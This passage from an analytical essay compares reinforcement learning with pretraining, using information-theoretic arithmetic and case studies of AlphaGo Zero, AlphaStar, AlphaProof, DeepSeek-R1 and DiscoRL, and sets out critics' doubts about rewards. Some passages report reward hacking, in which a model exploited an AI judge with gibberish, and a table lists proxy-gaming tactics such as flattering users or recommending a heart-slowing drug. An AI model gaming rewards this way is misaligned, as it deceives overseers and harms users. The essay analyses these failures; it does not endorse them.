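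How narrow the straw is can be calculated, as the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, does in a post on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded provides on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At a success rate of 50% this is 1 bit. At 1% it is 0.066 + 0.014 = 0.08 bits, because the agent was almost certain to fail and learns little from hearing that it did. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time also gets 0.08 bits.

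In pretraining, the model sees the right answer, whereas in RL it sees only whether its guess was right. Seeing the answer gives it −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it had assigned to that answer, so unlikely answers give the most. Patel's example is an untrained model completing "The sky is" from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. In pretraining, it learns that the next word is "blue", which gives it about 16.6 bits. In RL, it guesses "halcyon" and learns that this is wrong. This kind of right-or-wrong feedback gives about 0.0002 bits on average.

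In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares pretraining and RL by the amount of text a model has to process. He estimates that a token provides about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because a model that has already trained on a lot of text can largely predict the next word. As a rough check, he notes that GPT-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens and had about a trillion parameters, which can store some 30 trillion bits, or again 3 bits per token. At that rate, pretraining on 10,000 tokens provides up to 30,000 bits. The table compares this with an RL episode in which the model writes 10,000 tokens and then receives a pass-or-fail reward.

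| Success rate | Most bits per episode | Bits per token | Prediction provides more by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.00005 | 64,000 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 370,000 |

Ord's figure of 10,000 tokens is about what DeepSeek's first reasoning model used on a competition problem. He guesses that software tasks at the limit of what OpenAI's o3 model could do in 2025 took about a million tokens, which would make the factor at least 3 million. As developers ask agents to do more work independently, episodes get longer and a model can learn less from each token.

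The total information from a whole training run is also small. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of its reasoning model that learned by RL without human demonstrations of reasoning, on 5.3 million episodes, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines. At one bit each, that is at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. At Ord's rate, pretraining would provide as much from 1.8 million tokens, or a shelf of novels. If RL provides so little information, a model should be able to store what it learns in very few weights. Researchers at Thinking Machines tested this by freezing a model with 8 billion parameters and training only about 3 million added ones on school and competition mathematics. The model did as well as when they trained all of its weights.

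### Why so few bits go so far

Reinforcement learning has produced most of the recent gains in mathematics and programming, although, judging by the arithmetic alone, it should barely work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (July 2026), a blog post, notes that a model can improve markedly in as few as ten training steps. Its explanation is that a reward concerns the task itself, while most of what a model learns from predicting text does not. Ord concedes the same point, giving the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, which is information but useless.

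The post supports this by comparing RL with training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token. The second method provides thousands of times more bits than RL's verdict on an attempt, but the model improves less. On this view, the extra bits are mostly noise, since they teach the model to reproduce every incidental phrase along with the steps that mattered.

The explanation also implies that a few well-aimed bits can teach a model a task it can almost do already, but not a language from scratch. Patel reaches the same conclusion from his formula, since a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no information. Developers therefore first raise the success rate with pretraining and further training on examples of the kind of work they want. According to the 2026 post, this also explains why older game-playing agents needed millions of hours to learn Atari games that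 people pick up in minutes. People already know how to see and act, while the agents had to learn both from the score.

AlphaZero learned Go and chess without human games by playing against itself. An opponent of equal strength keeps the success rate near 50%, where each game provides the most information. A health assistant trying to improve a user's sleep has no opponent that improves along with it, and neither does a system running laboratory experiments. Somebody has to supply tasks of the right difficulty for them, and so far people do much of that work. In June 2026 Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers and scoring rules.

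Ord worries mainly about breadth. He thinks RL can take a narrow skill past human level, while pretraining gives a model its range because the text covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose to teach. DeepMind's Atari agents usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. He expects models that improve through RL to show fewer unexpected, untaught abilities, though he calls this a hypothesis. The 2026 post gives a different explanation for the same pattern, which is that neither method generalises far and pretraining only appears to because predicting text involves so many small tasks. If that is right, a varied enough environment could give an RL agent the same breadth, which the argument in "Reward is enough" requires.

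More computing power could compensate for some of the inefficiency. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* estimates from OpenAI's published benchmark results that RL training needs 10,000 times more computing power to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

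Rewards can also provide more than one bit per episode. The one-bit limit applies to a single pass-or-fail verdict at the end, and neither Silver and Sutton nor RL theory requires rewards to come that way. The health assistant, for example, gets a reading every day. In a task that allows partial credit, a finer score provides more information, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits of it. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) attributes the success of RL in programming to the feedback that code provides along the way, and argues that RL on code fails in the usual ways when the only feedback is a single number.

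Rewarding each step of reasoning in words has proved difficult. Karpathy described an experiment in which one language model judged another's solutions. The scores suddenly became almost perfect, but the solutions began sensibly and then lapsed into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the judge happened to rate at 100%. Silver and Sutton also want to bring back older tools such as value functions. According to the 2026 post, developers have tried these on language models, but simpler methods worked better.

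### Learning from what happens

Patel raises another objection to his own argument. An entrepreneur whose company fails after ten years has learned much more than the single bit of information that it failed. She has learned how customers, employees and investors behave, and she would have learned most of that if the company had succeeded. In RL terms, every observation improved her world model, whatever the final reward.

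An agent could do the same by predicting what it will observe next and correcting itself when it is wrong. Suppose half of a 10,000-token episode is text the agent reads, such as web pages, error messages and replies from people. At 3 bits per token, it could learn up to 15,000 bits from this text, compared with at most 1 from the verdict. A health assistant that tries one recommendation a week and gets a yes or no gains at most 52 bits a year. If it also reads the user's heart rate every minute, and each reading contains a tenth of a bit of new information, it gains about 52,600. The agent then needs the reward mainly to learn which of the futures it can predict are worth bringing about.

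This is close to the design that Silver and Sutton describe, and some theorems suggest that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model in any case. It also makes their two eras more alike, because predicting the next observation is the same kind of learning as predicting the next word, except that the agent's own actions produced the data.

The reply works only if the environment gives back more than a verdict and the agent learns from its observations. The first condition fails when a model reasons on its own about a mathematics problem, because the model writes all 10,000 tokens itself and the only outside information it gets is whether the answer was right. So the reply helps least with the problems on which RL has done best so far. Today's standard method for language models doesn't meet the second condition, because it only makes successful attempts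 more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely.

What the agent predicts must also matter to its goal. The objection to the bits in pretraining applies equally here, since a camera pointed at a tree provides an enormous amount of information about leaves, which may be irrelevant to that goal. The agent also sees only the results of its own actions, so it still has to explore. The 2026 post calls exploration "strikingly far from solved" and notes that pretraining has so far let developers avoid the problem. Under the big world hypothesis, which Sutton favours, no world model is ever complete, so the agent must keep learning.

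These conditions matter most for Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence. Without pretraining, its agent would have to get nearly all its knowledge from predicting its own observations, because rewards alone would provide far too little. Sutton and Javed accept pretraining as a start, so their agent would need to learn from its observations only what the pretraining text left out.

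## Controlled experiments in games, mathematics and code

Silver's plan for an agent that starts without human data grew out of experiments that he and his colleagues ran on board games at DeepMind. Rewards in games are exact and undisputed, so experimenters don't have to decide what to reward and can test whether an agent does better with or without human examples. Agents trained without them did better in Go but much worse in the video game StarCraft II. The best-known results in mathematics and code come from systems first trained on a great deal of human text.

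### Go without human games

AlphaGo became the first program to defeat a world champion at Go when it beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It had first trained on thousands of human games (Google DeepMind, 2017). A successor announced in 2017, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

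The program has one neural network, which takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). Before each move the program searches ahead. It follows 1,600 lines of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far or that it has rarely tried, and it uses v to judge the position at the end of each line. The share of the search that went to each move gives another set of probabilities, π, which usually picks much stronger moves than p because it takes account of what happens next. When the game ends, the result gives a number z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

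(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing. The squared term moves the network's estimate towards the actual result, and the other moves its first impression of a position towards the moves that the search preferred. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero gets round the one-bit limit on a pass-or-fail reward because its search provides a training target for every move. The extra information comes from the rules of Go, which let the program work out exactly which position any sequence of moves leads to. Over three days it played 4.9 million games and trained on 1.4 billion positions, counting repeats.

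AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, running on 4 of Google's TPU chips against its opponent's 48. The score is weak evidence about human data because the two programs also differed in their networks, search and hand-picked input features. To measure the effect of the network separately, Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same 2 million self-play games. A newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the older program's two networks into one added about 600 more. A player who leads by d Elo points should win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of games, so a 200-point lead means winning about three in four. The strongest AlphaGo Zero, a larger network that trained for 40 days on 29 million games, was rated 5,185, and the version that beat Lee was rated 3,739. Better network design could therefore account for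 most of the 1,446-point difference.

AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, was a fairer opponent. It used the same type of network, learning method and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it first learned from human games and kept handcrafted features and rollouts, which are quick simulated games used to judge a position. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11, close to the 87 wins in 100 predicted by their 327-point rating gap. Master's initial training on human games, its features and its rollouts together gave it no lasting advantage, though the match can't show which of them held it back.

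The cleanest comparison in the paper involves a network that only imitated people. Silver and colleagues took the same design as AlphaGo Zero's and trained it for three days to predict moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. This imitator played better at first. It also matched the moves of professional players more often, in 54.3% of positions against 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours and finished far stronger. (The main text adds that the imitator was better at predicting who would win professional games, but a table in the same manuscript gives it the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.)

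So a network can become better at predicting human moves without becoming better at Go, which supports Silver and Sutton's view that imitation has a ceiling. This network's ceiling was low, however, because the KGS games it imitated were amateur games, and it never learned from its own play. The experiment shows that imitation alone loses to self-play, but leaves open whether human games are a good starting point for self-play. Answering that would require comparing two programs with identical features and search, one that started from human games and one that did not, and Master does not provide that comparison.

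AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including standard corner sequences, and then came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. It learned about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them early.

"Without human knowledge" also needs some qualification, which Silver and colleagues provide. The program had the exact rules and used them in every search. Its designers matched the network to the grid of the board and used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. These facts fit on a page, though, and they describe the game rather than how to play it well.

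AlphaZero removed most of what was specific to Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes one generic algorithm that surpassed people at chess, shogi and Go. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, planned without using the rules. It learned its own model of how each game responds to a move and used that model to search, both in the board games and in Atari video games. This learned model is much closer to the world model that Silver and Sutton want for a health assistant, but MuZero still had to practise in the real games, which ran on exact rules.

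### StarCraft II with and without human replays

StarCraft II is a harder game to learn from scratch. Each player commands many units at once in real time, sees only part of the map, and learns who won only after thousands of actions. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the level of the best human players in 2019, but it began training by imitating human replays. It then improved through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human play.

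To test how much each ingredient mattered, AlphaStar's developers removed it and trained the agent again, a method called ablation. Without the human data, the agent was far weaker. This is close to the experiment that was missing for the Go programs, and its result favours human data.

An untrained agent can learn more from random play in Go than in StarCraft II. Two random players of Go still fill the board and produce a winner, but in StarCraft II they will hardly ever gather resources, build an army and attack, so they learn almost nothing about how to win. AlphaStar also had no search to provide a better target for each action, since a player who can't see the opponent's units can't calculate what will happen next. Human replays took the place of both exploration and search at the start. An ablation shows only the result of a given method with a given amount of computing power, so better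 exploration or a longer run might have narrowed the gap. But AlphaGo Zero's success doesn't imply that they would have closed it.

The result is directly relevant to Ineffable Intelligence, which intends to use no pretraining. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that three of the company's new co-founders worked on AlphaStar, including Junhyuk Oh, who led its reinforcement learning and will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable. Presumably they believe they can solve, without human data, the exploration problem that human replays solved for AlphaStar.

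### AlphaProof, the essay's own example

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the details of AlphaProof that the essay left out. Silver co-wrote the paper, which was published in *Nature*.

The program writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language. At each step it sees a *state*, which lists the known facts and what is left to prove. It then writes a *tactic*, an instruction for advancing the proof, which Lean either carries out or rejects. The program receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs score better. When a proof splits into parts, only the longest part counts. If one part takes 3 tactics and the other 7, the total is −7 rather than −10, which encourages the program to divide a problem into pieces of similar difficulty. As in AlphaGo Zero, a network proposes actions and estimates their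 value, and a tree search improves on its proposals.

The essay and the *Nature* paper describe the data differently:

| | Silver and Sutton's essay | Hubert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human text and code read first | Not mentioned | About 300 billion tokens, read roughly 50 times over |
| Human proofs | About 100,000 proofs | About 300,000 pairs of a state and the tactic a person used there |
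| Generated by the system | 100 million more proofs | About 80 million problem statements, translated from 1 million human problems |

The figures for human proofs are compatible, since 100,000 proofs with three tactics each would yield 300,000 pairs. The figures for generated material count different things. The 80 million are problems for AlphaProof to attempt, and Hubert and colleagues do not say how many proofs it found. AlphaProof settled most of these problems, but not all, so it could have reached 100 million proofs only by proving many statements more than once.

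The bigger omission is the human text. Hubert and colleagues call this stage an "essential foundation" for learning from the much smaller set of formal proofs. People also supplied the problems. In Go, self-play produces positions to learn from, starting from an empty board, but mathematics has no such starting point. The DeepMind team therefore collected about a million human-written problems and translated them into Lean with a version of Gemini, Google's language model. Experts first translated some 2,500 problems by hand to train it. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), it got 60% right on the first try. Its errors did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement and learn from the attempt.

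AlphaProof then learned mostly from its own attempts at proofs. A scheduler gave priority to new problems and to those AlphaProof had solved on some recent attempts but not all, and lowered the priority of those it always or never solved. This favoured problems it had a roughly even chance of solving, where the outcome is most informative. The network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs, and one example in ten still came from the human proofs until the end of training.

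Throughout this phase, Hubert and colleagues tested the network on problems kept out of training, using the same amount of search each time. Its solve rate rose steadily from the level it had reached by imitating human proofs. By the end it solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search steps, a rate earlier versions could not match even with vastly more steps. This comparison supports Silver and Sutton best, because the network's design and the test stayed the same and only the experience grew.

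More computing power per problem improved the results further. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in two collections that the experts had written in Lean, one with 258 non-geometry IMO problems and the other with 189 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest.

| Average computing per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% | 27.9% |
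| 12 hours on one TPU | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 500 TPU-days, with extra RL | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The extra RL in the bottom row is training for a single target problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variations on it, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on those until it can solve the original. The highest Putnam score that Hubert and colleagues report for an earlier system is 5.3%.

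At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved, taking two to three days on each. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, bringing their combined score to 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Human experts translated the non-geometry problems into Lean. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

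AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. Combinatorics was also its weakest subject among past IMO problems, where it solved 20.3% even with the extra RL, against 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. The translator was weakest in the same subject, so AlphaProof may have had fewer faithfully translated problems to learn from, although even experts find combinatorics hard to express in Lean.

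AlphaProof supports the claim that experience can take a system well past its human examples, but not that experience can replace them, because nobody has reported a version that began without human text. Hubert and colleagues also point out that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, whereas research mathematics requires inventing new ones.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The essay also cites DeepSeek, but the "zero" in R1-Zero doesn't mean what it meant in Go. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped the usual stage of training a model to imitate worked solutions, but they started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a fully pretrained language model. Its pretraining text contained 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*. At Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, this text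 could have provided about eight million times as much information as the 5.3 million pass-or-fail verdicts R1-Zero received.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts. A fixed rule compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against tests. (It also rewarded attempts that kept to the requested layout.) The training method then scored each attempt against the others:

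A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the reward of one attempt and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16. If 4 attempts are right and earn 1 while 12 are wrong and earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each right attempt scores +1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one scores −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all 16 fail, they are all equal to the average and the model learns nothing from that question. A network with random weights would fail every time, so this method can't start from nothing as AlphaGo Zero did.

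Reinforcement learning (RL) worked very well on a pretrained model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from repeated attempts raised it to 86.7%. Without anyone showing it how, the model began to write longer solutions, check its own work and try alternative approaches. The experiment can't establish whether RL gave the model new abilities or drew out ones it already had from pretraining. Guo and colleagues lean towards the view that pretraining had already provided much of the ability, writing that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". Later work with language models addresses the question more directly.

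They also built a more usable model, R1, from the same base. They trained it on thousands of examples with a conversational, human-like style of reasoning, then used RL, then did another round of each. Testing it along the way gave a rough comparison between learning with and without human-style examples:

| Test | R1-Zero: reward only | R1 after human-style examples | R1 after first RL stage | Finished R1 |
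|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

In mathematics and science, R1-Zero, which was trained by reward alone, did better than the model trained to imitate examples. The first RL stage after imitation closed only part of the gap, and the finished R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME but not on the other two tests. On programming and open-ended requests, imitating the examples worked better than reward alone. The comparison is imperfect because a few thousand examples are very little next to millions of attempts, and because R1 was also rewarded during its RL stages for keeping to one language, which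 slightly lowered its performance. Guo and colleagues added that reward because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read.

They did not use a neural network to score reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges. For general requests, where no rule can check the answer, they used a learned judge of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the final 1,700 training steps, since longer training with it led to reward hacking (a high reward obtained in a way the designers did not intend). They believe that this kind of RL can surpass people wherever a reliable verifier exists, and that writing, for example, has none.

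### A learning rule found by experience

People designed the learning rules for all these systems, including the formulas used by AlphaGo Zero and DeepSeek. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule with one that a computer found. Oh is the AlphaStar researcher who has since joined Ineffable, and Silver is also an author.

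The method, DiscoRL, has two loops. In the inner loop, agents play games and change their behaviour using a learning rule. In the outer loop, the system changes the rule so that agents that follow it collect more reward. The agents also learn to make predictions, but the researchers do not specify what to predict. In a human-designed rule, the prediction is typically the value function. Oh and colleagues found that the predictions DiscoRL discovered identified other things, such as large upcoming rewards and how undecided the agent's policy would soon be.

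Disco57, the rule discovered by training on Atari games, scored 13.86 on those games and beat human-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a blogger's summary. The score is an interquartile mean, which averages the results after dropping the best and worst quarters. On the usual scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Because the system developed Disco57 on these same games, the rule's results on other games are better evidence of how well it works in general. It also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which were not used to discover it. Another rule, Disco103, became stronger still after training on a more varied set of environments.

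DiscoRL extends the argument of "The Bitter Lesson" from what an agent knows to how it learns. It doesn't test the value of human data, since the rules it was compared with also trained agents on game scores. It also depends on simulators more heavily than the other experiments, because judging one version of a rule means letting agents learn with it for a while.

### The conditions behind the successes

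All these agents trained in environments where they could fail without harm and start again. AlphaGo Zero averaged about 19 games a second over its three-day run. A health assistant that tried one recommendation a week would need 94,000 years to see as many outcomes as that run produced, and it could never return a user to her state before a bad recommendation. The table lists each system's training conditions and whether it had human data before RL began, because these limit the conclusions its success can support.

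| System | Exact rules | Simulator or checker | Free restart | Reward | Human data first? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Yes, and the agent has them | The board game | New game | Win or loss | **No** | Experience can replace human data |
| MuZero | Yes, but the agent plans with a model it has learned | Board games, Atari | New game | Win or loss, or game score | **No** | The same, for an agent that plans without the rules |
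| AlphaStar | Yes, with part of the map hidden | StarCraft II | New match | Win or loss | **Yes:** replays | Experience improves on a human start, and did far worse without one |
| AlphaProof | Yes, the logic of Lean | Proof checker | New attempt | −1 per tactic until the proof is complete | **Yes:** text, code, proofs, problems | Experience goes well past human examples |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Yes, for checking answers | Known answers, code tests | New attempt | Right or wrong | **Yes:** 14.8 trillion tokens | Reward can replace worked solutions once a model is pretrained |
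| DiscoRL | Yes | Atari and other games | New game | Game score | **No** | Experience can replace a human-designed learning rule |

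## Critics who doubt that rewards and simulators exist outside narrow domains

Critics of Silver and Sutton's thesis doubt that most valuable work offers the quick, exact rewards and easy restarts of Go or formal proof. Some add that an agent could not begin to learn without human data. Silver and Sutton now disagree about whether an agent should learn in a simulator.

### Few tasks come with a checker

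In the July 2025 blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that how easy it is to train AI to do a task depends on how easy the result is to verify. He calls this the verifier's law and lists five properties that make a task suitable for training. The table applies them to a contest problem and to three of the rewards that Silver and Sutton propose.

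| Property | Contest problem with an answer key | Spanish exam results | Heart rate, sleep and activity | Carbon dioxide levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what is good | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | No, months | No, weeks or longer | No, years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, with many students | Yes, with many users | No, there is one atmosphere |
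| The result closely tracks quality | Yes | Roughly | Loosely | Hardly, for any single action |
| The check can rank solutions | Yes, by averaging many attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the contest problem has all five. Wei is an optimist who expects AI to solve every solvable problem of that kind within a few years. The pessimism comes from applying his law to other work, some of which is harder to check than to do. For example, he notes that a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment to propose and years to test.

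Progress in 2025 fits the law. Karpathy's review of that year, quoted in *Note (2025-12-20 06:31)* (2025), credits most of the gains to companies running RL on verifiable rewards for much longer. Wei also points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. This is weaker evidence, because tests that are slow to mark rarely become popular benchmarks.

Sutton also thinks mathematics is a special case. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel asked him why the training that produced gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad couldn't extend to other fields. Sutton answered that mathematics is mostly computation, much like ordinary planning, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world responds to its actions. The distinction is reasonable, but it weakens his own essay, which relies heavily on AlphaProof.

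The best reply to the verifier problem is that people can make a task easier to check. Wei gives the examples of writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests, which takes work once but makes every later check easy. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, adds that parts of a problem may be checkable when the whole is not, and that an agent could build its own checks as it works. For example, a program can check whether a contract defines every term and whether every law it cites exists. A contract can pass all such checks and still be a bad deal, so partial checks help most when getting the parts right also gets the whole right.

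Researchers could also test Wei's law by deliberately adding errors to a good checker. Suppose they train copies of a model on the same mathematics problems, but give some copies a checker that is wrong at random one time in five. For a model that succeeds half the time, each verdict then provides 0.28 bits instead of 1, so the model should need about 3.6 times as many attempts to learn as much. If it stopped improving, verifiability would matter even more than this calculation suggests. To refute the broader doubt, researchers would need to show that a model trained only on checkable tasks also improved at uncheckable ones, such as writing business plans, which they could judge years later by how the businesses had done.

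### Slow outcomes and credit for them

Random errors in a checker mean that an agent needs more attempts to learn. Real-world outcomes also arrive slowly and depend on much besides the agent. Silver and Sutton suggest exam results as the reward for a language tutor and carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on global warming. Both problems are much worse for carbon dioxide levels than for exam results.

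Suppose, with invented figures, that students' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and that a better way of teaching adds 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, a tutor needs about

2 × 2.8² × (10/2)² = 392

students on each method. A company with a million users could run hundreds of such comparisons every term. A tutor that learned from one student taking three exams a year would need about 260 years for a single comparison. Exam results can therefore work as a reward, but only for an agent that pools many students, and such an agent learns mainly what suits the average student.

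Carbon dioxide is a much worse case. Raising its concentration in the atmosphere by one part per million takes about 7.8 billion tonnes of the gas, so an agent's proposal that cut emissions by 10 million tonnes a year would lower the concentration by at most 0.0013 parts per million after a year. The annual rise varies naturally by around half a part per million, about 400 times that effect, partly because forests and oceans absorb different amounts each year. Averaging would take some 150,000 years of readings to reduce the variation to the size of the effect. In practice the agent would have to measure emissions where they occur, such as at a power station, and trust a climate model for the rest.

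Patel raised the problem of delayed rewards with Sutton, giving the example of a start-up founder who finds out only after ten years whether the company made money. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning. A chess player who takes an opponent's piece becomes more confident of winning, and that rise in confidence rewards the move long before the game ends. Similarly, a founder who signs a big customer becomes more confident of success, which reinforces the work that led to the sale.

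Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, wrote that he doesn't find this answer "particularly compelling" and suspects that people learn from such long projects by some means other than RL. Some arithmetic supports his doubt. In the simplest version of temporal difference learning, information about an outcome moves back one step each time the agent goes through the whole sequence. Someone who makes one important decision a week makes 520 in ten years, so an agent that started with no idea what leads to success would have to run about 520 companies before the outcome affected its estimate of the first decision. Other versions update every step at once, but they credit good and bad decisions alike, which is Karpathy's complaint about RL on language models.

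Sutton has two ways to shorten this. An agent with a world model can simulate the sequence many times, as in Dyna, an older algorithm that he and Silver mention in their essay. He also told Patel that one digital agent can pass what it learns to every copy, an advantage he considers far more important than learning from people. Both would help, but the agent still has to get its world model from some source. A human founder can judge her first customer because she has seen or read about other companies. An agent that got its first estimates the same way would be learning from human data.

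Karpathy also objects that people don't merely repeat whatever worked. After solving a problem, they review it and decide which parts went well. Microsoft has tested a version of RL that adds a similar step. A model makes an attempt, reflects on it, tries again with what it has learned, and then trains on the successful corrections. This method did better than standard RL on agentic reasoning and tool-use tasks. Feedback on these tasks still came quickly, so the experiment is evidence about how to work out which steps deserve credit, and much less about how to learn from delayed rewards.

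A school trial could test whether outcomes are too slow and noisy to learn from. Researchers could give the same tutoring program to two groups of several thousand students, training one version on teachers' ratings of its lessons and the other on end-of-term exam results. If the critics are right, then after a few terms, students taught by the exam-trained version should do no better on a new exam set by an outside board. If they do better, that would also be good evidence for Silver and Sutton's claim that human prejudgement limits what an agent can learn.

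### Quick signals are loose proxies

An agent can avoid long delays by learning from signals that arrive sooner. Silver and Sutton's list of grounded signals includes likes, visits, sales and profit, which businesses already record in large numbers. These are usually *proxies*, measurements that stand in for what someone wants. The British economist Charles Goodhart pointed out in 1975 that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control, and a proxy used as a reward may fail in the same way.

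| Signal | How soon it arrives | What someone wants from it | A way to improve the signal alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | Seconds | Good advice | Flatter the user |
| Visits to a website | Minutes | Useful pages | Write misleading headlines |
| Exam results | Months | A student who can speak Spanish | Drill old exam papers |
| Profit | Months to years | A company that lasts | Put off maintenance |
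| Resting heart rate | Weeks | A long, healthy life | Recommend a drug that slows the heart |

Many of the fastest reward signals are only loosely tied to the goal they are meant to measure. The closest measure of a long, healthy life is how long the user lives, which is known too late to use in training. Likes arrive quickly but are poor proxies, while exam results and health are better measures but arrive slowly, so advocates of grounded rewards can't use either kind to answer the objections about both delay and proxies. The narrow domains are those with signals that are both fast and accurate, such as whether a program passes its tests.

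A loose proxy can still be useful. Suppose a signal has a correlation of 0.7 with the real goal and its errors are random. If an agent tries 1,000 options and picks the one with the highest signal, that option will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the signal and 2.3 above average on the goal. The proxy becomes unreliable when the agent can find options that raise the signal for reasons unrelated to the goal, because the correlation people measured beforehand no longer holds for the options the agent favours.

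Silver and Sutton anticipate the objection that rewards are scarce outside narrow domains. They propose a reward computed by a neural network that selects and combines signals according to the user's goal, so that "improve my fitness" might become a mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps. The mixture would then be adjusted according to the user's satisfaction. They describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the grounded signals below it. A mixture would be harder for an agent to exploit than a single measure, and the feedback could correct mistakes that the user notices. But satisfaction is a quick signal, and a user can be satisfied with a tutor that teaches her little. Whether such feedback could steer a strong agent is also a separate question from whether good rewards are plentiful.

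Sutton was blunter when Patel asked him what the reward should be for a generally capable agent, saying that "the reward function is arbitrary". In chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it might be nuts. He would also add a reward for understanding the environment better. An arbitrary reward is enough for a theory of intelligence, since an agent that became superhuman at attracting likes would still have a superhuman ability, and would probably have learned a lot about people. The objection from proxies is therefore weak against the claim that experience produces ability, but stronger against the claim that the ability will be for things people want.

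The school trial could also test this objection. The tutor could learn from scores on its own daily quizzes while an outside board examined the students twice a year. If the critics are right, quiz scores will keep rising with more training after exam scores level off or begin to fall. If both kept rising through, say, a hundredfold increase in training, the quizzes would be a good enough reward for that subject.

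### Simulating people, markets and bodies

A simulator would avoid long delays, since an agent could go through ten simulated years in an afternoon. But Karpathy doesn't expect AlphaZero's success to carry over, because Go is such a simple, closed environment that he can't see what the equivalent would be in "the messiness of reality". He calls Go essentially a harder version of tic-tac-toe.

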